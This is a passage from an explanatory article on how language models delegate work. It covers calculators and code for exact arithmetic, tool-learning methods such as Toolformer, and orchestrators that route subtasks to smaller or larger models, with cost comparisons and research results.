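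A calculator that handles long integers would get all 220 right if it received the right numbers. But the model could still make a mistake when copying the numbers into the call, which would take 2,000 digits for the longest sums.

### An expression or a program

Models commonly hand off arithmetic in two ways. In the simpler one, the model writes an expression, such as 340 * 0.85 * 0.92 for the refund, and a calculator evaluates it.

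Designs differ in what happens to the result. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the model writes CALCULATOR and an expression, and the software uses the result as the answer. This prevents the model from miscopying the result, but also from using it in a further step. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model calculator buttons as actions separate from its vocabulary. The model presses one button at a time, and after pressing equals it returns to writing ordinary text. Their system beat text-based calls by 26.3% on a puzzle that asks for an equation with a given result, such as making −4212 from 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4 (2900 − 5911 − 1205 + 4).

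The other way is to have the model write a program. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, trace this to program-aided language models, a method from 2022 in which the model wrote its solution as code and an interpreter ran it. For the refund, the program might be:

```python
price = 340
fee = 0.15
rate = 0.92
print(round(price * (1 - fee) * rate, 2))
```

For a single refund, a program's only advantage over a calculator is that its variable names show what each number is for. A program helps more when the calculation has many parts. To convert the 1,200 returned orders from July into euros at each day's rate, a model with a calculator would have to write out 1,200 multiplications, while a program can do them in one loop. Commercial models now often run code for large calculations.

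A program's arithmetic is exact only if it stores numbers in a suitable format. The usual 64-bit format keeps 15 to 17 significant digits, which is why JavaScript rounded the 18-digit product in sanand0's check. Python's whole numbers have no such limit, but its decimals normally use the same format, so a model can write correct code and still get a slightly wrong result.

### What can still go wrong

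The most serious failure is a wrong expression, because the calculator will evaluate it correctly and can't detect the mistake. If the model writes 340 * 0.15 * 0.92, it gets 46.92 euros, which is the fee, not the refund. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to write calculations for an exact procedure to carry out, and the model wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems. Larger models presumably do better.

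The model may also not call the tool. This can depend on the prompt, as in the experiments on letting models decide. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a Gemma-3 model never called the calculator under the instructions written for Qwen3. Sato points out that models may skip the call for small numbers, where a mistake is less likely but still possible.

Finally, the model can misuse or ignore a correct result. When Mohsenvand trained the small model by reinforcement learning, the reward required the reply to quote the result the calculation had returned. On the 619 school word problems where the trained model called the exact procedure, it solved 327, while the original model solved 368 without it. Mohsenvand attributes the drop to weaker reasoning over several steps, a side effect of the training.

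### Does a model without a tool have to memorise every sum?

Kang and colleagues proved a result that seems to settle the matter in favour of tools. It concerns a model that has to say whether a + b = c is true, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1 and c can be as large as 2M − 2. When a and b are below 1,000, there are about 2 billion such statements.

Their lemma says that any learning method that gets close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

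I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)

X is the set of training examples, θ is the model's weights, and P is a statement drawn from the same distribution as those examples. The left side, called mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the examples. The right side means that this amount grows at least in proportion to the cube of M, so a range ten times as large makes the minimum a thousand times as large. With a tool that checks sums, this quantity is zero, because the model only has to pass the statement to the tool and its weights can be the same whatever examples it saw.

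The lemma leaves out the possibility that the model learns to add. Each column of an addition depends only on two digits and a carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and these cover numbers of any length. A learning method that always produced weights for column addition would make no errors and store nothing about the training examples. This contradicts the lemma, which Kang and colleagues state for every learning method. The lemma describes a model that treats each sum as a separate fact. That assumption was reasonable in Houliston and colleagues' theorem about databases, because a person's birthplace can't be worked out from a rule.

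Kang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for tools. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters got much worse at checking calculations as the number of three-digit terms grew, while the accuracy of one with 3 billion stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop. The researchers then had small models produce 64 solutions to each competition mathematics problem. The model wrote code to check each solution's arithmetic and discarded the ones that failed, and a scoring model chose among the rest. With this check, the 1-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. But the check can discard correct solutions, and it made results worse on geometry and on the hardest problems.

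### A learned procedure with a guarantee

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad shows that a model can learn the procedure exactly. It lays out an arithmetic problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. In addition, these cells hold a column's two digits and the carry. The model gives the digit to write and the new carry, and ordinary software writes them on the grid and moves to the next column. Multiplication, division and square roots work in similar small steps.

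The model's input is only the three cells, so there are only 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand proved that if the model is right on all of them, its steps are right on numbers of any length. Before training, the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 12 of them right. After training, it got all of them right and solved all 220 problems in the comparison with the larger models.

A second theorem shows that testing can't give the same guarantee for ordinary written reasoning, where each step can depend on everything the model has written so far. A model that reasons this way can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem.

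The guarantee covers the model's steps, but not the software that moves the view or the choice of which sum to do. Sketchpad is also slow, taking a median of two seconds on a laptop for sums of up to 20 digits. It is hard to say whether it does arithmetic inside the model or with a tool, because the model computes every digit but the software stores the intermediate steps and runs the procedure.

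### Whether to improve arithmetic inside models

Kreitner and colleagues call both calculators and long reasoning "crutches". To use a calculator, a model has to detect that a calculation needs one, write the expression and wait for the result, and each step adds delay or a chance of error. The model also can't use the intermediate numbers in its internal computation. The researchers argue that these drawbacks would add up for someone analysing thousands of measurements.

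Kreitner and colleagues' alternative, BitTokens, gives every number a single token that contains its 64-bit form. They tested it only in small models trained from scratch, which learned to add, multiply and divide almost perfectly without writing out any working. These models still struggled with powers and standard deviations, and they were worse at averages than models that wrote one digit at a time. BitTokens also would not produce exact products of long integers, because the 64-bit format keeps at most 17 digits.

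Others want better arithmetic in the model for practical reasons. Sato notes that a system without tools is simpler to maintain, and that small multiplications come up in the middle of longer reasoning, where a mistake can make every later step wrong. But Ni points out that many proposed improvements, such as writing digits in reverse order, work mainly when developers train a model from scratch. People who use existing models have to rely on further training, longer reasoning and tools.

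The case for leaving exact arithmetic to tools predates today's leading models. In *Math is hard*, Marcus compared a pocket calculator with a 2-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained specially for arithmetic. The model got 85% of five-digit products right. The leading models now get much longer products right, but a calculator still needs no training. A tool call also leaves a record of the expression, which anyone can run again, while a wrong answer from a model may look exactly like a right one.

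The two sides are partly talking about different uses. A model comparing offers in its reasoning may need only a rough figure, and calling a tool for each offer would be slow. The shop will pay the refund, so an exact calculation is worth a few dozen tokens. The model still needs some sense of numbers to use the calculator well. If it misplaces a decimal point and writes 340 * 0.85 * 9.2, the calculator will return 2,658.80 euros. The model can catch the mistake only if it works out for itself that a 340-dollar order, less a fee and converted at a rate below 1, must come to less than 340 euros.

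## Handing part of a task to a smaller specialised model

In the refund case, the shop has to choose between letting the main model write the Portuguese reply and passing the job to a separate translation model. Passing it on is a tool call, but the tool is itself a neural network, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that called it. A calculator multiplies 340 × 0.85 × 0.92 correctly, whereas a translation model might turn "within 30 days" into "after 30 days" in fluent Portuguese. The main model can catch that error only if it reads Portuguese well, in which case it could probably have written the reply itself.

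### From expert modules to models that call models

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a router, itself a trained neural network, sends each message to one of several "experts". Some experts are neural, such as a general language model or a smaller one trained for a single task. Others are symbolic, meaning ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. An expert's output can be the answer or go to another expert. If no other expert fits the message, the router sends it to the general model.

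Karpas and colleagues mainly wanted to make up for what language models lack, such as current and private information and reliable arithmetic. They also wanted to reduce the cost of training. A model trained further on one task did better at it than a general model, but a separate huge model for every task was too expensive. Training one model on a new task also made it forget earlier ones, so developers had to retrain it on all of them. With separate experts, a developer who adds a translator has to train only the translator and the router.

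A neural expert accepts ordinary text, so the router can pass the message on. A calculator needs the exact numbers and the operation, and Karpas and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to extract these from questions. Trained only on single-digit sums, it handled nine-digit ones perfectly. But a version trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6% of questions right when the numbers were spelled out as words. With a translator, the request is easy to write, but few people can tell whether the reply is right.

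*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) replaced the trained router with a general model, ChatGPT. ChatGPT split a user's request into subtasks and chose a model for each from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, based on their descriptions. Software ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT summarised their results. This let a language model take on work with images and speech, but it is harder to say how well the specialised models did that work. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the test set built for HuggingGPT doesn't score the models' outputs, because hosting and running so many models is expensive.

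### How Toolformer learned to call tools

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to choose among tools without anyone labelling when a tool was needed. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools:

| Tool | What runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Atlas, a language model that retrieves passages before it answers | "Where was the Knights of Columbus founded?" returns "New Haven, Connecticut" |
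| Wikipedia search | A BM25 retriever | "Fishing Reel Types" returns a short extract |
| Calculator | The four basic operations, rounded to two decimals | 27 + 4 * 2 returns 35 |
| Translator | A model with 600 million parameters that translates into English | "sûreté nucléaire" returns "nuclear safety" |
| Calendar | A program that takes no input | Returns today's date |

The first tool, Atlas, is a RAG system that GPT-J calls. Atlas reads the retrieved text and returns only the answer, whereas the search tool returns text in which GPT-J has to find the answer.

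The training had four steps:

1. Schick and colleagues showed GPT-J a few examples of calls and had it add similar ones to ordinary web text. The software picked the positions where GPT-J gave a high enough probability to starting a call, and GPT-J wrote several candidate calls for each.
2. The software ran all the candidates.
3. The software kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict.
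4. Schick and colleagues trained GPT-J on the same web text with the surviving calls inserted.

For step 3, they measured how badly GPT-J predicted the text after the call. This quantity, the loss, is

L(z) = −Σ w × log p(token | z, the text before it)

The sum runs over the tokens that follow the call, and z is whatever the software puts in front of the text. The weight w is 1/3 for the first token, falls to 1/15 for the fifth and is zero after that, so a call has to help with the words right next to it. The software kept a call if

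min(L(nothing), L(call)) − L(call and result) ≥ τ

The threshold τ was different for each tool. The minimum accounts for clues in the question itself. A question that mentions the Nile's length in kilometres might help GPT-J predict "kilometres" without any answer, so the result has to improve the prediction more than the question alone does.

In the sentence "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers", a call to the question-answering tool could be placed just before the number. If the result raised the probability of the next token from 0.01 to 0.9 (invented figures) and changed nothing else, the loss would fall by 1/3 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 1.5, which is enough to keep the call if the threshold is 1.

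The filter makes mistakes. For the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", a search returned an unrelated article about a song called "Fast Train", which still lowered the loss by 0.92. Schick and colleagues think that a little of this noise helps, because it teaches the model not to trust every result. Useful calls were rare for some tools. At a threshold of 1, the question-answering tool had 18,526 training examples, the translator 1,034 and the calculator 994.

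After training Toolformer, Schick and colleagues had the software start a tool call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, so the model didn't fully control when to call a tool. On one set of factual questions, this raised the share with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. They also allowed only one call per question, so Toolformer couldn't, for example, fetch an exchange rate and then multiply by it.

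### What each tool was worth

On three sets of school maths problems, Toolformer answered an average of 37.9% correctly, compared with 7.5% for GPT-J and 14.6% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger than GPT-J. Wang and colleagues calculated the average gain over GPT-J for each type of task, while the last column below, calculated from Schick and colleagues' results, compares Toolformer with the same trained model with its tools switched off.

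| Task | Main tool | Gain over the original GPT-J | Gain over Toolformer without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Calculator | +30.4 | +25.9 |
| Completing a statement with a missing fact | Question answering | +14.7 | +11.8 |
| Dates and facts that change | Several | +13.0 | +12.5 |
| General knowledge questions | Wikipedia search | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| Questions in six languages about an English passage | Translator | −0.2 | +0.9 |

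Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the top and bottom rows to what language models are good at. The models do arithmetic badly, so a calculator helps a lot. They were built for language, so handing a translation to another model may not add much. Wang and colleagues extend this argument to summarising and judging the mood of a text. A specialised model for any of these jobs is another neural network, often with fewer parameters and less training than the model that calls it.

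The reasoning is plausible, but the translation result is weak evidence for it. The −0.2 combines an average loss of 1.1 points from further training on web text with a 0.9-point gain from the translator, which helped slightly in all six languages. GPT-J also did poorly without a translator. It answered 11.3% of the questions in their original languages and 24.2% when they were in English, so good translations could have added about 13 points. Toolformer gained less than one, partly because it didn't always call the translator, which it used for only 7.3% of the Hindi questions.

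The question-answering tool, Atlas, is also a neural network, and it produced the second-largest gain. Atlas could search Wikipedia, but GPT-J couldn't in that test because Schick and colleagues had disabled the search tool. A tool seems to help when it has something the model calling it lacks, such as exact arithmetic or a corpus.

Newer language models translate better than GPT-J did, so they gain less from calling a separate translator. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model as strong as GPT-4 might already do better than models built for one language task. The shop's main model is far stronger than GPT-J, so handing the translation to a model with 600 million parameters would probably make the Portuguese worse.

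A small model can still help a stronger one with a narrow task it was trained for. In *Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey et al., 2025), GPT-4o planned each step in ordinary words and a small model turned the plan into a correctly formatted tool call. The small models were trained on about 11,000 synthetic examples covering 30 tools. On simulated retail customer service, GPT-4o completed 45% of tasks with a 4-billion-parameter helper and 37% alone. On airline tasks, the same helper lowered the score from 29% to 25%, while a 12-billion-parameter one raised it to 31%. When working alone, GPT-4o was only prompted to use the right format. The study left out its built-in function calling, which would have been a stronger baseline. The small model that picks tools in TxAgent also owes its advantage to training on a narrow task.

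### A small caller with strong specialists

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual arrangement by having a small model call larger ones. Its 8-billion-parameter orchestrator splits a task up and decides which tools or other models handle each part, taking up to 50 turns. The tools include web search, a code interpreter and much larger models, such as GPT-5 and a 72-billion-parameter maths model.

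Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. A failed attempt earned no reward, while a successful one earned a weighted sum of scores for correctness, price, speed and use of the tools the user had asked for. Each attempt's price score depended on the other attempts in its batch. If the cheapest cost 2 cents and the most expensive cost 10, they scored 1 and 0, and an attempt that cost 5 cents scored (10 − 5) / (10 − 2) = 0.625. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator couldn't simply learn to favour one tool.

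They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many subjects; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in simulated customer service. Cost and time are averages per question on the first two:

| Caller and its tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
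| GPT-5, ordinary tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Untrained 8B model, ordinary tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Trained 8B orchestrator, ordinary tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

An 8-billion-parameter model with no tools scored 3.2 on HLE, so nearly all of the orchestrator's score on that benchmark came from the tools and models it called. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, because it mostly sent work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker version of itself. The untrained 8B model relied too heavily on GPT-5. Training improved its choice of model, which cut the cost by two-thirds and raised all three scores.

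The orchestrator's lower cost is better established than its higher accuracy. It beat GPT-5 by only 2.3 points on FRAMES and 2.5 on τ²-Bench, though Su and colleagues describe these margins as wide. In their own tests, GPT-5 scored only 77.7 on τ²-Bench, compared with its published score of 84.2. When they swapped in larger models that the orchestrator wasn't trained with, it scored 22.0 on HLE at a cost of 34.8 cents, and still did better than the other callers given the same models.

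These results fit Wang and colleagues' reasoning if it is restated in terms of how strong the calling model is relative to the tool. A weak model gains from handing off almost any difficult task, while a strong one gains only when the tool does the task better or more cheaply than it would.

### Teams of small models and learned delegation

Small models can also work together without a large one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator three helpers, one each for searching the web, running code and reading files. They compared this team with a 32-billion-parameter model that used the same kinds of tools directly. When the orchestrator and the large model both wrote out their reasoning, the two systems tied at 23.0% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The team scored higher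 on competition maths, 55.0% to 45.0%, and slightly lower on graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and factual questions that take several steps.

Whether the planner reasoned affected accuracy far more than the size of the helpers did. With helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the 8B planner scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% on GAIA when it reasoned, and 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3% when it did not. Having the helpers reason too improved accuracy only slightly and added 6.1 seconds per question, compared with 0.6 seconds for the planner's reasoning. All of these scores are low by current standards, and the models come from a single family, so the pattern may not hold for stronger ones.

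Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide both whether to split a task and which of nine commercial models should do each part. Apart from small adjustments for individual turns, their reward for a right answer is

R = 1 − 0.1 × c

where c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, for a well-formed plan. Cost can therefore lower the reward for a right answer only to 0.9, and a cheap wrong answer never pays better than an expensive right one.

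Training raised the model's score on 13 sets of tasks from 48.1% to 77.0% and cut its cost from about 18 cents per question to 10. The best competing system that splits up tasks scored about 66% at $1.21 per question. During training, Cui and colleagues hid the names of the larger models. In an earlier version of the system, showing the names improved accuracy by less than one point in each domain but raised the cost from 16 cents to 82, because the model learned to rely on well-known brands.

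In Cui and colleagues' tests, the rival system ToolOrchestra scored about 44% at 81 cents per question, which is hard to reconcile with Su and colleagues' own results. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since the tasks and the larger models were different and Cui and colleagues were testing a competitor's system. But Su and colleagues also found that their orchestrator did worse with unfamiliar models, so some of the gap may be real. How well an orchestrator delegates seems to depend partly on which models it was trained with.

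An orchestrator can also get better at delegating without training. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026) uses an orchestrator that never works on the task directly. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, selects the relevant background, and picks the helper's tools and model. After each round of tasks, another model reads the records of what worked and what it cost, then edits the orchestrator's instructions. This raised the orchestrator's GAIA score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

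### What delegation costs

Delegating saves money only if it costs less for the main model to write the request and check the reply than to do the work itself. Suppose the customer in Lisbon replies that a shop assistant promised her free returns. One of the models then has to search the 20,000-token record of her chats with the shop for that promise.

The prices come from *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026). For GPT-6.1 Sol, a million tokens cost $2 to read for the first time, $0.10 to re-read from a cache, and $10 to write. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on one workstation, reading costs $0.039 per million tokens and writing costs $1.25. The token counts are invented. The main model starts with 10,000 tokens of cached conversation. The table leaves out the cost of writing the final answer because it is the same either way.

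| Step | Main model reads the record | Small model reads the record |
|---|---|---|
| Main model writes the call or request (50 or 100 tokens) | 0.05 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Main model re-reads the conversation (once or twice) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reading the 20,000-token record | 4.00 | 0.08 |
| Small model reasons and writes a report (400 tokens) | – | 0.05 |
| Main model reads the report (200 tokens) | – | 0.04 |
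| Main model opens the quoted passage to check it (50 tokens written, 500 read) | – | 0.15 |
| Total | 4.15 cents | 0.62 cents |

Delegation saves about 85%. But if the document were the 500-token returns policy, the main model could read it for 0.25 cents, while delegating would cost 0.54 cents. With these figures, the two options cost the same when the document is about 2,000 tokens long.

If the main model catches every bad report and then reads the record itself, the small model could fail up to 85% of the time before delegation cost more than not delegating. Mistakes that the main model misses are much more expensive. If the small model wrongly reports a promise and the shop waives the fee, the shop loses 51 dollars, so one such mistake in about 1,400 requests would cancel the saving.

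Reports that something is in the record are also easier to check than reports that it isn't. If the small model quotes a promise, the main model can open that passage, but if the small model reports that nobody promised anything, the main model would have to read the whole record to be sure.

The Portuguese reply is not worth delegating to a translation model, however cheap that model is. The main model would first have to write the reply in English, which takes about as many tokens as writing it in Portuguese, and the shop would then pay for the translation as well.

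Gu and Lin tested delegation on real tasks by having GPT-6.1 Sol hand searching, reading and testing to Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark both with and without this help. Delegation cut the average cost from $2.11 to $0.81, including the small model. As in the invented example, the saving depended on the amount of work. Tasks that took the main model fewer than 25 calls on its own cost about 60% as much with delegation, not counting the small model, and 11% of them cost more. Tasks that took over 200 calls cost about a quarter as much. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with delegation and 25 without.

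### What gets lost between caller and helper

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, isolated the effect of the handover by using the same model as caller and helper. They asked four models for lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one version, a single agent could search the web itself. In the delegated version, the caller had to send each question to a helper that could search.

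The single agent and the delegated version both averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training ended. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegated version 66%. The worst case was GPT-5 on economic growth figures for 2025, where delegation cut accuracy from 89% to 35%. Delegation did worse in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10.

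In one of their records, a caller looking for the publication year of a new book, *The Calamity Club*, mistook it for a film and told the helper to search for one. In another, a website blocked the helper from opening a page, but the helper didn't report this, so the caller kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling helpers to report failures improved the results only slightly. Callers also rejected correct replies. When one helper reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the caller, which had recalled 2022, concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

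Outdated knowledge can therefore make a caller write a worse request and misread the reply. The problem should be smaller when the caller asks about text in its context, such as the chat record, because it relies less on memory.

Callers are also poor at judging when to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 166 office-style tasks into 89 that call for helpers and 77 that one agent can do efficiently enough. Delegation generally raised costs. It still helped most open models finish more tasks in fewer steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with it. Ding and colleagues attribute the waste to unnecessary or repeated delegation and to unverified results. The helpers in *MS-Eval* were specialised through their instructions and tools, whereas Gu and Lin also moved the work to a much cheaper model. This helps explain why only Gu and Lin found large savings.

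### Does most agent work suit small models?

*Small language models are the future of agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Belcak and colleagues, makes the strongest claim in its title. Five of its eight authors also worked on ToolOrchestra. Gu and Lin argue more narrowly that an agent spends most of its steps finding files, running tests and reading documents, and that few of those steps seem to need a leading model. Using a leading model for them means paying its full price at each step and having it re-read the conversation every time. In Gu and Lin's DeepSWE runs, Qwen3.8-27B took over about 24 code searches, 30 file readings and 12 test runs per task without reducing the number of tasks solved. A model with 2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, did as well in that role.

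Small models can do most of the steps in a task without handling most of its difficulty. Working alone on 30 of the same programming tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model solved five and the 2-billion-parameter model solved none. The small models were useful because a much stronger one decided what to ask them and made the important changes itself. A short instruction told the main model to delegate investigation and testing, write the code itself, and check any fact that a fix depended on. Without the instruction, the system with the 2-billion-parameter helper solved 22 tasks instead of 30.

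The instruction also accounts for about three-fifths of the saving. When GPT-6.1 Sol followed it but delegated to copies of itself, the cost fell to 60% of the original. It solved 34 tasks, more than with either small helper, though the extra tasks may be luck because results vary from run to run. The saving depends on how the main model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and has less routine work to hand over, so its cost fell only to 69%.

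In both ToolOrchestra and Uno-Orchestra, a small model specially trained to delegate is in charge. It sends the hard parts to larger models, so neither system shows that small models make larger ones unnecessary. The evidence supports using small models for much of the routine work in an agent, and sometimes for planning, as long as a stronger model handles the parts they can't do.
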